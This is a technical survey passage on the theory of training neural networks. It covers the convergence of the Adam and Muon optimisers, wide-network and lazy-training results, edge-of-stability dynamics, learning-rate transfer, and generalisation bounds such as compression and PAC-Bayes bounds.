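The remaining error is easiest to explain at β₁ = β₂ = 0, where each step is η times the sign of the gradient. Suppose a model predicts every customer's insurance claim with the same number, w, and is trained under squared loss. Nine customers in ten claim nothing and the tenth claims £10,000, so the best prediction is the mean, £1,000. While w is between £0 and £10,000, on average nine steps in ten lower it by η and one raises it by η. The prediction therefore falls towards £0, the median. A larger β₂ makes v steadier, so the size of each gradient affects the step again. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* reports a theorem by Steffen Dereich and colleagues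 that, on a class of quadratic problems, Adam converges to the true minimum if and only if the data are symmetric.

The theorem does not cover the settings used in practice. The proof requires 1 − β₂ to be at most a constant times (1 − β₁ⁿ)/n⁵, where n is the number of batches. With β₁ = 0.9 and 1,000 batches, this limit is a constant times 10⁻¹⁵. For language models, 1 − β₂ is 0.05, and n can be far larger than 1,000. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the power of n is tight, and it may well be far higher than necessary. On the counterexample with β₁ = 0, a value of about 4/n² for 1 − β₂ is already small enough when n is large.

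The advice to raise β₂ for small batches has better experimental support. In one cited study of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the best β₂ was 0.999 for a batch size of 64, 0.99 for 512 and 0.95 for 2,048 or more.

The same question of order applies to step sizes. Toint (2023), in *Divergence of the ADAM algorithm with fixed-stepsize*, constructed a function that has a slope of −1 at 0, η, 2η and so on, where η is the step size, and oscillates in between. Starting from 0, Adam encounters the same slope at every step and moves right by exactly η each time, for ever. This happens without noise and for every β₁ and β₂. But the function is built around a fixed η, which is three times the classical limit of 2/L for gradient descent on it, and the example doesn't apply to shrinking steps.

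### Muon's approximate orthogonalisation

Adam treats a network's weights as one long list, while Muon treats the weights of each layer, and the running average M of their gradients, as matrices. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction and scales it by a *singular value*. A few pieces often dominate M, so a plain gradient step hardly changes the weights along the others. Muon *orthogonalises* M, which means setting all its non-zero singular values to about 1 while keeping the directions the same.

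Computing the pieces exactly would be slow. Muon divides M by its overall size, which puts the singular values between 0 and 1, and then applies the following update five times:

X ← a·X + b·(XXᵀ)X + c·(XXᵀ)²X

This is a *Newton–Schulz* iteration. It needs only matrix multiplications, and it changes each singular value s separately, to as + bs³ + cs⁵. The textbook coefficients are 15/8, −5/4 and 3/8. Jordan and colleagues tuned theirs by experiment and arrived at 3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315. The effect on a small and a large singular value is as follows:

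| Iterations | Textbook, from 0.01 | Textbook, from 1 | Muon, from 0.01 | Muon, from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 1 | 0.010 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.019 | 1 | 0.034 | 0.701 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 1 | 0.118 | 1.114 |
| 3 | 0.066 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.721 |
| 4 | 0.123 | 1 | 1.093 | 1.090 |
| 5 | 0.228 | 1 | 0.699 | 0.696 |

Muon's coefficients raise small values much faster, but the results never settle at 1.

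*Convergence of Practical Muon* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that, on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, Muon was about twice as computationally efficient as AdamW, which is Adam with weight decay (a slight shrinking of all weights at each step). It also cites DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that DeepSeek trained with Muon on 33 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process.

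### A proof for the coefficients in use

Most earlier proofs for Muon measured how far its update was from an exactly orthogonalised one. With the textbook coefficients, larger singular values stay larger, 1 stays at 1, and this distance shrinks rapidly with each iteration. None of this holds with the tuned coefficients, and in the table a singular value of 0.01 ends up slightly above 1. Many theorists therefore analysed exact orthogonalisation or the textbook coefficients, though Wang and colleagues know of no large commercial model trained publicly with either.

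Bounds based on this distance can be very large even with the textbook coefficients. Five iterations leave a very small singular value very small, and some of these bounds are inversely proportional to the smallest singular value after the iterations. In one attention layer of a Llama model, the singular values of the momentum spanned about eight orders of magnitude, enough to multiply such a bound by more than a million.

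In September 2026, Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by dropping the requirement that the update be nearly orthogonal. Their proof needs only two facts about the function q that five tuned iterations apply to a singular value:

0.696·s ≤ q(s) ≤ 485·s and q(s) ≤ 1.21 for 0 ≤ s ≤ 1

The lower limit means that the update D always points substantially in the direction of the momentum M. After the initial scaling, the squares of the singular values sᵢ add up to 1 (unless M is almost zero). The alignment of M with D is therefore

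|M|·Σ sᵢ·q(sᵢ) ≥ 0.696·|M|·Σ sᵢ² = 0.696·|M|

The upper limits keep the length of D bounded. If M is close to the true gradient, each step lowers the loss by at least a fixed multiple of η·|∇f|, minus an error of order η². Adding up the steps bounds the average gradient as before.

Wang and colleagues keep M close to the gradient by choosing the settings based on the planned number of steps, T. The step size is proportional to T^(−3/4). The momentum coefficient β approaches 1 as T grows, with 1 − β proportional to T^(−1/2), so M averages over more batches. Under the three standard assumptions, the average gradient then shrinks at the rate T^(−1/4), the same as for stochastic gradient descent.

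They describe this as the first such guarantee for Muon with both the tuned coefficients and weight decay on non-convex losses. The weight decay in the theorem also shrinks as T grows. Xun Qian and Peter Richtárik had already proved a T^(−1/4) rate for the tuned coefficients without weight decay, but their bound grows with the size of the matrix.

Wang and colleagues also report that their bound improves on the best known bound for AdamW by a factor of √d, where d is the number of weights. This comparison depends on how the gradient is measured, because the AdamW bound limits the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, while theirs limits its Euclidean length. If all entries are about the same size, the sum is about √d times the length, and the advantage disappears. The advantage is largest when a few entries are much larger than the rest.

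The theorem also doesn't show any benefit from the tuned coefficients, since the textbook ones get the same rate. To find a benefit, Wang and colleagues used a quadratic loss that curves 100 times as sharply in one direction as in each of the 100 others. With the best possible step sizes, Muon needed an eighth as many steps to cut the loss a millionfold with the tuned coefficients as with the textbook ones.

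### Where Muon fails to converge

A month before that proof, Do, Dereich and Jentzen (2026) published a negative result in *On MUON optimization* for a model with one weight, as in the insurance example. A single number has no directions to equalise, so orthogonalising it keeps only its sign. If Muon trains on one customer at a time without momentum, it therefore predicts a claim near £0, as sign-based Adam does.

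Momentum and larger batches average the gradients of several customers before Muon takes the sign. This makes the distribution less lopsided, but some skew remains. Do and colleagues proved that with squared loss, skewed data and any fixed momentum, Muon misses the minimum for almost every batch size, even with shrinking steps. They also proved that the miss is small for large batches. On a class of strongly convex problems, the expected squared distance from the minimum after n steps is at most

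C·(ηₙ + 1/b)

where ηₙ is the step size, b is the batch size and C is a constant. For stochastic gradient descent, the corresponding bound has no 1/b term. Do and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 Pro or GPT-5.6 Pro supplied the core ideas for ten of the proofs in the paper.

The August and September theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about momentum. Software usually keeps the momentum coefficient β at 0.95, as in the negative result, so the optimiser averages over roughly 20 batches however long training lasts. In the positive result, longer runs use a larger β and average over more batches, so the skew fades. With its constant set to 1, the formula for β in that result gives about 0.998 for 176,000 steps, the length of one published Muon run.

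*Last-Iterate Stationarity of Muon with Finitely Many Newton-Schulz Iterations* (2026) reaches similar conclusions about the final weights, which are the ones people use. Noise can prevent convergence when step size and momentum are fixed. If the step size shrinks and the momentum rises during training, the gradient converges to zero, but a counterexample shows that no rate of the form T^(−c) is guaranteed at every step. Such a rate holds for all but a vanishing fraction of steps, and stopping at one of the exceptions could leave a comparatively large gradient.

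### Constants, stationary points and new data

For real networks, nobody knows the constants L, Δ and σ, and L may not exist. For a network with two layers of one weight each and the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)², the curvature in the direction of w₁ is 2w₂², which has no upper limit. ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, also create kinks where the gradient jumps. *Muon with Finite Newton-Schulz* (2026) extends stationarity guarantees to such losses and finds that stopping Newton-Schulz after a few iterations helps, because an exactly orthogonalised update can change abruptly between steps.

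The constants in the proofs can also be large. For one weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the explicit constants of Wang and colleagues give a bound of about 750·(LΔσ²/T)^(1/4), while the short proof for stochastic gradient descent gives 1.7·(LΔσ²/T)^(1/4). Muon would need about 40 billion times as many steps for its bound to reach the same value. Since Muon competes with the best optimisers in practice, this gap mostly reflects how loose its bound is. Computing the full gradient of a large language model is impractical, so Wang and colleagues checked the rate on an image network with 118 million parameters, where the gradient broadly followed the predicted curve.

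The theorems also don't bound the loss at the point training reaches. In the two-weight network, the gradient is zero at w₁ = w₂ = 0, where the loss is 1, although the lowest possible loss is 0. *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (2024) proves that Adam and stochastic gradient descent can fail to reach a global minimum when training deep ReLU networks. A network can have a low loss without being at a global minimum. Explaining why training so often reaches a low loss requires arguments about the network itself.

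Finally, an optimiser can reach a small gradient on the training set just as well with shuffled labels, so a small gradient implies nothing about errors on new examples. Training that uses each example only once is a partial exception. Every batch is then a fresh sample, so f can stand for the expected loss on new data. The theorem then shows that the gradient of that loss becomes small, though the loss itself may still be high.

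Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Muon on Transformers for Next-Token Prediction*, studied a one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained it using Muon with exact orthogonalisation, first on which token follows which, then on which token in a text to attend to. They proved how fast the training loss falls and gave a lower bound on the probability of the correct next token in some unseen texts. The guarantee requires that each token have one fixed successor, that the correct answer always be the successor of some token in the text, and that this token occur in the training texts at least as often as any other. It covers a new text only if comparisons learned from training texts with the same last token rank the token whose successor is the correct answer above all the others.

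## Gradient descent on neural networks: when training provably succeeds

The convergence theorems for Adam and Muon guarantee a small gradient but not a low loss. No efficient algorithm is likely to find the best weights for every network and dataset, because that problem is computationally hard even for a tiny network. Any guarantee of a low training loss must therefore restrict the data, the network or the starting point.

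### A three-node network that is hard to train

In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988), Blum and Rivest studied a network with two hidden units and one output unit. Each unit is a perceptron, which outputs + or − by comparing a weighted sum of its inputs with its own threshold. They proved that deciding whether any weights make this network fit a given training set is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find such weights whenever they exist.

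Their proof translates a puzzle that was already known to be NP-complete. Given some people and some committees, the puzzle asks for two teams such that no committee lies entirely within one team. Take Ann, Bob and Cat, with one committee of Ann and Bob and another of Bob and Cat. Each person gets one input, and the training set is as follows:

| Example | Ann | Bob | Cat | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
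| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | + |
| Ann alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | − |
| Bob alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | − |
| Cat alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | − |
| Committee 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | + |
| Committee 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | + |

If the output unit returns + only when both hidden units do, each person alone must be rejected by at least one hidden unit. The people the first unit rejects form one team, and the others form the second. If a unit accepts "nobody" but rejects Ann and Bob separately, both their weights must be negative enough to bring the total below the threshold. The unit then also rejects the two together, which is wrong because they are a committee. Suitable weights therefore exist exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Here one team is Ann and Cat, and the other is Bob. The hidden units can use the weights (−1, 3, −1) and (3, −1, 3) and accept any total above −½. Six more examples, with three extra inputs, rule out other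 ways for the output unit to combine the hidden units.

This result concerns the worst case for a fixed network, and the same data may be easy to fit with a larger one. For example, Blum and Rivest showed that training is again NP-complete if the output unit computes the XOR of the hidden units and inputs can take three values. But a perceptron that also receives the product of every pair of inputs can fit any data that this network can fit. For 100 inputs, the products add about 5,000 inputs, and linear programming can find the weights in polynomial time.

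### Why very wide networks train

Thirty years later, Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent reaches zero training error on a network with one hidden layer, provided that the layer is wide enough. With m ReLU units, their network is

f(x) = (1/√m) · Σ aᵣ · max(0, wᵣ·x)

Each aᵣ is randomly set to +1 or −1 and stays fixed. The weight vectors wᵣ start at random values drawn from a normal distribution, and training minimises half the sum of the squared errors. The loss is not convex in the weights, so the proof instead tracks how the predictions change during training.

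Let u be the list of predictions on the n training examples and y the list of labels. If the steps are tiny, the predictions change at the rate

du/dt = H·(y − u)

where H is an n-by-n matrix with the entries

Hᵢⱼ = (xᵢ·xⱼ) × (share of hidden units that are active on both xᵢ and xⱼ)

If H stayed fixed, this would be the same mathematics as linear regression. The errors would shrink exponentially, and the smallest eigenvalue of H would set the speed. The proof shows that H hardly changes:

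1. At the start, the active units are a random sample, so in a wide network H is close to its average over all random starts. The smallest eigenvalue of that average, λ₀, is positive as long as no two inputs are parallel.
2. While the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above λ₀/2, the squared error falls at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t). The total correction is then finite, and no weight vector moves further than a constant times √n·|y − u(0)|/(√m·λ₀). This distance shrinks as m grows, because many units share the work.
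3. A unit can switch on or off for some input only if it started within that distance of its switching point. Few units in a random start are so close, so few switch.
4. With few switches, H stays close to its starting value and its smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2.

The argument can use the lower limit on the eigenvalue to prove that limit without being circular. If the eigenvalue ever fell to λ₀/2, there would be a first time at which it did. The argument holds up to that time and shows that the eigenvalue is still above λ₀/2 then, which is a contradiction.

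When gradient descent takes steps of size η, with η at most of order λ₀/n², the squared error after k steps is at most (1 − ηλ₀/2)ᵏ times its starting value. Optimisation theorists call this a *linear rate*, meaning the error shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step.

The average of H is an example of the *neural tangent kernel*, which Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced in 2018. For any network, the kernel of two inputs is the dot product of two gradients, each measuring how the output on that input responds to small changes in the weights. Jacot and colleagues showed that, as the layers become infinitely wide, training behaves like a kernel method with this kernel fixed. Like a kernel support vector machine, the wide network then learns a weighted sum of features that were fixed before training.

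### How wide the network must be

The theorem of Du and colleagues requires a width of order

n⁶/(λ₀⁴·δ³)

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. For inputs of length 1, λ₀ is at most ½. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the formula gives at least 1.3 × 10²³ hidden units if its unspecified constant is 1. With the constant in the step size also set to 1, halving the squared error could take 5.5 million steps.

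More similar inputs require a wider network. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) gives the average H entry for two inputs at an angle θ as cos θ·(π − θ)/2π. For a training set of two inputs, λ₀ is 0.5 if they are at right angles but 0.035 if they are 10 degrees apart. The required width scales as 1/λ₀⁴, so reducing the angle from 90 to 10 degrees multiplies it by about 42,000.

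Du and colleagues used only simple probability inequalities and expected that better ones would reduce the required width. In their experiments on 1,000 random inputs with random labels, wider networks trained faster, their units switched less often, and their weights stayed closer to their initial values. The mechanism in the proof therefore seems to operate at widths far below what the proof requires.

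The theorem's only assumption about the labels is that they are bounded, so it holds even when the labels are random. For the same reason, it implies nothing about errors on new examples. It also doesn't conflict with Blum and Rivest's NP-completeness result, because their network has two hidden units regardless of the size of the training set.

Allen-Zhu, Li and Song extended the result to deep networks and stochastic gradient descent in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (2018). Their theorem covers plain, convolutional and residual networks. It requires only that no two inputs be too close together and that the width exceed some polynomial in the number of examples, the number of layers and the inverse of the smallest distance between inputs. They proved that the loss surface is almost convex around the random starting point, over a large enough region for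 training to finish inside it. They compared their result with *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), whose bound on training time for plain networks grows exponentially with depth. They conceded that their polynomials are quite large and may not apply in practice, and wrote that most of the size comes from handling the kink in the ReLU function in the worst case.

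### The objection that such training is lazy

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) shows that almost any model with adjustable parameters can be made to train this way by multiplying its output by a large number, provided the output starts near zero. The fast convergence may therefore have little to do with neural networks, which is a more basic objection than the required width.

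A model with one weight, w, shows the effect. Its output is α·(w² − 1), and training starts at w = 1, where the output is 0, with a target of 3. With α = 1, the weight has to move to 2, and the slope of w² − 1 doubles from 2 to 4 on the way. With α = 100, the weight only has to reach about 1.015, and the slope hardly changes, from 2 to 2.03. The curve is nearly straight over that range, so training is about as easy as linear regression. This is *lazy training*, in which the model behaves throughout like its linear approximation at the start.

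The scale of the output has the same effect in a real network. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) repeated an experiment from the lazy-training paper in which a network of 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. With an output multiplier of 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss fell. With a multiplier of 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the directions of the smaller network's three units. In this "rich" regime, the network learns which features of the data matter. A lazy network uses the random features it started with, and its hidden layers represent the data in almost the same way after training as before.

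Feature learning affects how much data a network needs. Simon and colleagues cite proofs that fully nonlinear networks can learn from fewer examples than kernel methods when the label depends on only a few directions in a high-dimensional input. They report that kernel theory often overestimates how many examples a network needs. But they also cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a narrower task) takes place close to the lazy regime, so the kernel results may be more relevant to fine-tuning than to training from scratch.

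Proofs about training with feature learning exist, but each covers a special case. Dividing the output by m instead of √m makes the weights move further, and several groups used this scaling in 2018 to describe an infinitely wide layer as a population of units that changes during training. Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach analysed convergence in that limit, but Du and colleagues noted that the argument for ReLU units was formal rather than rigorous. Allen-Zhu and colleagues point to follow-up work on three-layer residual networks that provably learn functions no kernel method can learn as efficiently. For deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no ReLUs, theorists can solve the training equations exactly from certain starting points. These networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first. Simon and colleagues write that no unified framework has emerged for networks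 that are nonlinear in both their weights and their inputs.

### Training at the edge of stability

Standard proofs for other smooth losses have a step-size limit similar to the one for linear regression. A full-gradient step is guaranteed to lower the loss only if the step size η is below 2/L, where L is an upper bound on the curvature. In a neural network, the curvature changes as the weights move. One possible explanation for why training works is that the curvature happens to stay below 2/η.

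Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the curvature and found that this is wrong. They trained networks using the full training set at every step and tracked the *sharpness*, the largest curvature in any direction. One network had two hidden layers of 200 units and learned from 5,000 small photographs with η = 0.01, so the threshold 2/η was 200. The sharpness rose steadily until it reached 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, a little further each time, as they would in a linear regression with too large a step, and about 215 steps later the loss jumped.

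In linear regression, the swings would have grown forever, but here the loss soon started to fall again, unevenly in the short term but consistently over longer periods. The sharpness hovered at or just above 2/η for the rest of training. Other architectures, tasks and step sizes gave the same pattern. When the researchers reduced the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness immediately started rising again until training was back at the edge of stability. Momentum changes the threshold, and in runs with momentum the sharpness levelled off at the new value.

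Users could avoid the edge by taking smaller steps, but training would then take more of them. In one comparison, a step size small enough to stay below the threshold needed 3,700 steps, while a larger one needed 1,000. When a larger image network called VGG was trained with steps close to infinitely small, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. The classical limit on the step size therefore fell from 0.32 to 0.0009, so a step size that looks safe at the start may be more than 300 times too large later.

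The textbook theorem is true, but its condition fails during ordinary training, so it can't explain why training works. The kernel theorems don't explain it either. In the 2021 experiments, sharpness rose less in wider networks, and in the infinitely wide lazy limit it doesn't rise at all.

### Central flows

The textbook analysis approximates the loss by a bowl with a fixed curvature. Alex Damian and colleagues showed in work published in 2023 that keeping one more term in the approximation explains why the swings stop growing. Write the weights as an average position w̄ plus a swing of size x along the sharpest direction u. If S is the sharpness, the gradient at the actual position is approximately

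∇L(w̄) + x·S·u + ½x²·∇S(w̄)

The middle term changes sign with each swing and cancels out over time. The last term contains x², so it has the same sign on both sides and doesn't cancel. Since each step moves against the gradient, the last term reduces the sharpness that caused the swings, and larger swings reduce it faster.

Take a loss with two weights, x and s:

L = ½·s·x² − 0.005·s

The curvature along x is s. While x is near zero, the second term makes the loss fall as s rises, so training increases s. Once s passes 2/η, x swings back and forth by growing amounts. The slope along s is ½x² − 0.005, so the steps reduce s whenever |x| exceeds 0.1. When s is back below 2/η, the swings shrink and the cycle repeats. If s neither rises nor falls in the long run, x² must average 0.01, which we can conclude without tracking individual swings.

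Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, applied this reasoning to whole networks. With several unstable directions, the exact swings are often chaotic, so the researchers described only the average path. When one direction is unstable, it follows

dw/dt = −η·[∇L + ½σ²·∇S]

where σ² is the average squared swing. They set σ² to the only value that keeps the sharpness at exactly 2/η. The resulting smooth path, the *central flow*, is the path of steepest descent after removing the part of the gradient that would change the sharpness. What remains still points downhill, so the loss along the central flow never rises. The measured loss is this falling value plus a contribution from the swings, which is why it goes up and down.

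Cohen and colleagues compared these predictions with real training runs. In one run, which trained a transformer for images with η = 0.01, the sharpness reached the threshold at about step 2,900, and a second direction became unstable at about step 3,600. The weights stayed close to the central flow throughout but moved far from the path of ordinary steepest descent. The predicted σ² also closely matched the measured size of the swings. Central flows accurately predicted smoothed loss curves for several other architectures, and for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. According to its central flow, RMSProp also moves towards flatter regions, where it can take larger steps.

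This is strong evidence, but it isn't a proof. Cohen and colleagues derived the flows informally and justify them by how well they fit. Nobody has yet explained why the sharpness of realistic networks tends to rise. The flow also depends on the gradient and sharpness at every point along the path, so finding out where the path leads requires computing it. A full proof exists for much simpler cases. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function and proves that, from a large region of starting points, gradient descent ends with a sharpness close to 2/η.

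The central flows also assume that each step uses the whole training set, but people almost never train networks this way. In stochastic gradient descent, the sharpness doesn't settle at a fixed value, although larger steps and smaller batches keep it lower. Extending central flows to stochastic gradient descent is an open problem.

### Learning mechanics and learning-rate transfer

Simon and colleagues, including Cohen and Jacot, consider results like these the beginning of a science they call *learning mechanics*. They propose to study training as physicists study motion, by predicting large-scale quantities such as loss and sharpness and testing them by experiment. They prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to rigorous bounds on the worst case, and they expect the theory to fail for some small or specially constructed networks. They argue that every theory in physics also breaks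 down somewhere, and that students learn these limits along with the theory.

Their most practical example is learning-rate transfer. The best learning rate usually depends on the width of the network, and searching for it on a very large model is expensive. To see why it changes, take an output that is the weighted sum of m hidden units, each with the value +1 or −1, and train only the output weights on one example with half the squared error as the loss. A step of gradient descent changes each weight by η times the error, and the m changes all push the output in the same direction. The step therefore multiplies the error by

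1 − ηm

The best learning rate is 1/m, which is 0.01 for 100 units. Using 0.01 with 10,000 units would multiply the error by −99. But if we write the learning rate as η₀/m, the best η₀ is 1 at every width.

Greg Yang and colleagues worked out how to scale the learning rate and the starting weights with width in real networks. They found that if training neither diverges nor leaves the network's output unchanged as width grows, there are two possible limits: the features either stay frozen during training, as in the neural tangent kernel, or keep changing. The scaling that keeps them changing is the *maximal update parameterisation*, or μP. In a 2022 experiment with transformers on a dataset of Wikipedia text, the best learning rate fell as the width grew under the standard scaling, but stayed almost constant under μP. A team can therefore tune the learning rate on a small model and use it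 on a large one.

The theory behind μP concerns infinitely wide networks, so it doesn't guarantee that the best learning rate stabilizes at the widths people use. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) gives what it calls the first proof of transfer, for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one weight matrix after another. A step of gradient descent changes each matrix by the learning rate η times a gradient, so the product of the new matrices, and therefore the training loss, is a polynomial in η. The paper proves that the best learning rate converges as the width grows. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) studies how fast transfer occurs over longer training, also in linear networks. For transformers, where the method is most useful, the evidence is still mainly experimental.

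### Relying on predictions without proofs

Someone relying on a learner for a new problem may object that a pattern in past training runs doesn't guarantee anything about the next one. A theorem covers every dataset that meets its conditions, including unusual ones that no experimenter tried. Adam is a good argument for this view because it can fail on simple problems despite years of success in practice, and a theory of average behaviour could easily miss those problems.

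But a theorem is less useful when its conditions are unrealistic. A user who set the step size for VGG by the textbook rule at the start of training would soon lose the guarantee without noticing. The width theorem can give a guarantee before training starts, but only for networks far wider than anyone could build. μP, by contrast, gives a good learning rate even for networks that no proof of learning-rate transfer covers.

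How much proof is needed depends on what happens when the prediction is wrong. If a transferred learning rate turns out to be bad, the team will see it in the loss curve and lose some computing time, so a well-tested regularity is a reasonable basis for the choice. In Lipton's case of automatic retraining, there may be nobody watching the loss curve. Neither μP nor a central flow guarantees that a given run will reach a low loss, so the system would have to check the result automatically before using the new model.

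For a network of ordinary width and a new dataset, nobody can usually prove before training that the loss will fall below a chosen level. Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody could guarantee in advance that deep learning's optimisation methods would work on a new problem, and for these networks that is still true. He also wrote that nobody understood how the methods worked, which is now too strong. Researchers can explain why gradient descent survives steps that should make it diverge, and can predict its average path closely when it uses the full training set. Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic about the theory, still call the current understanding primitive and say that people find training methods largely by trial and error.

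## Error bounds for neural networks and language models

A network that fits its training data perfectly may still do badly on new examples. The kinds of error bound that work for the perceptron and the support vector machine are nearly always vacuous for neural networks. A 2016 experiment showed that better constants alone would not fix this.

### Networks that memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained networks on CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. They then replaced every label with a random one and trained the networks again. One of them was a small version of the Inception image network, with 1.65 million weights:

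| Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real, with random cropping and weight decay | 100% | 89.05% |
| Real, with neither | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random, with neither | 100% | 9.78% |

Training on the random labels required no new settings and only moderately more time. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network learned 95.2% of the random labels.

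The last two rows differ only in the labels, so a bound on the generalisation gap that depends only on the network, the training procedure and the number of examples must have the same value in both. The gap is 90 percentage points on random labels, so the bound must be at least 90 on the real labels too, where the gap is only 14. This rules out the VC bound and the Rademacher bound for the whole class as explanations of the good result. It also rules out bounds based on *uniform stability*, which measures the most that replacing one training example can change the model's loss, whatever the labels are.

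The network is more than large enough to memorise its training data. Zhang and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d features. For their cropped CIFAR10 images, that is about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth as many as the small Inception network had.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the networks that training can reach do not form a simple class. If they did, training could not have fitted the random labels. A bound that distinguishes real labels from random ones has to depend on the data or on the particular network that training found.

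### Uniform convergence on the networks that training finds

After 2016, researchers developed many bounds that use the trained weights, such as their distance from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that such bounds can get worse as the amount of data grows. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, updating the weights after every example. As the number of training examples n increased, the test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43), but the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With 16 times as much data, the test error would fall to less than a third of its original value, while the bounds would grow more than sixfold. The bounds scaled better with n when the networks were trained on larger batches.

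They also proved that uniform convergence can fail completely, even if one counts only the classifiers that training produces. Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few coordinates that determine its label and D coordinates of pure noise. The learner takes one gradient step from zero, so its weights are the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. With 1,000 examples and about a million noise coordinates, the score for the right label is as follows:

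| Input | Score for the right label |
|---|---|
| New example | about 4, give or take 1 |
| Training example | about 36, give or take 1 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | about −28, give or take 1 |

The informative coordinates add 4 to the score in every row. The noise in a new example is almost unrelated to the weights, so it rarely changes the prediction, and the true error is about 0.003%. The weights include each training example's own noise, which adds 32 to that example's score. Reversing the sign of that noise subtracts 32, so the classifier gets the example wrong.

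The classifier therefore has almost no generalisation gap, yet it misclassifies every example in the reversed dataset. Positive and negative noise are equally likely, so the reversed dataset is exactly as likely as the original. A uniform bound that holds with 95% probability can fail on 5% of datasets, but that 5% must be the same for every classifier. For at least 90% of datasets, the bound must then hold on both the dataset and its reversed version. The classifier trained on one of the two has a true error near 0 but an error of 1 on the other. The bound must be at least as large as that difference, so it must be close to 1.

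Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect experimentally in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to distinguish points on two concentric spheres. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified every moved point, although its test error was low. They conjecture that deep networks generally learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have tiny irregularities around the training data.

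Their theorem concerns two-sided bounds on the gap between true and training error, whereas a guarantee only needs to limit how far the true error exceeds the training error. They note that existing techniques are difficult to make purely one-sided. Uniform convergence may also still work when training includes weight decay. In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero leaves a classifier with few weights, a low error and a good bound, but that bound doesn't carry over to the original classifier. Most successful bounds for neural networks likewise cover a simplified or altered version of the network.

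### Bounds from description length

The finite-class bound in the first section gave every candidate model an equal share of the permitted failure probability. The shares can be unequal, as long as someone fixes them before seeing the data. Choose a code that describes each model in a string of bits, with no string forming the beginning of another. The quantities 2^(−K), where K is the length of a model's string, then add up to at most 1. If each model gets the share δ·2^(−K), Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all models at once,

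true error ≤ training error + √((K·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

This is a *compression bound*. It depends on the length of the trained model's description and no longer on the number of other models in the class.

The price is steep. Leaving out the small confidence term, a gap of 0.1 requires

K/n ≤ 2 · 0.1² / ln 2 ≈ 0.029 bits per example

or one bit for every 35 independent training examples. CIFAR10 allows about 1,400 bits, while the small Inception network takes up 53 million bits at 32 bits per weight. ImageNet allows 4.6 kilobytes.

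A sharper version applies when the training error is zero. A model with true error p fits n independent examples with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to the model's share and again ignoring δ gives

true error ≤ 1 − 2^(−K/n)

so a true error of at most 10% allows 0.15 bits per example.

This formula also gives a sensible bound for random labels. If a network has memorised the labels, anyone with the images and the network's description can reproduce them. Random labels with ten classes contain log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits each, so on average the description must have at least that many bits per example. The bound is then at least 1 − 2^(−3.32), or 90%, which is the error of random guessing. On real labels, the same type of network might have a much shorter description and therefore a much lower bound.

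*PAC-Bayes* bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, extend the idea to classifiers that draw their weights at random from a distribution Q for each prediction. The user fixes another distribution P, the *prior*, before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

true error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n)

Both errors are averages over the random weights. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q/P) over weights drawn from Q. It is zero if Q equals P and grows as Q concentrates on weights that are unlikely under P. If a model has probability 2^(−K) under P and probability 1 under Q, the divergence is K·ln 2, and the bound becomes the compression bound with a slightly larger confidence term.

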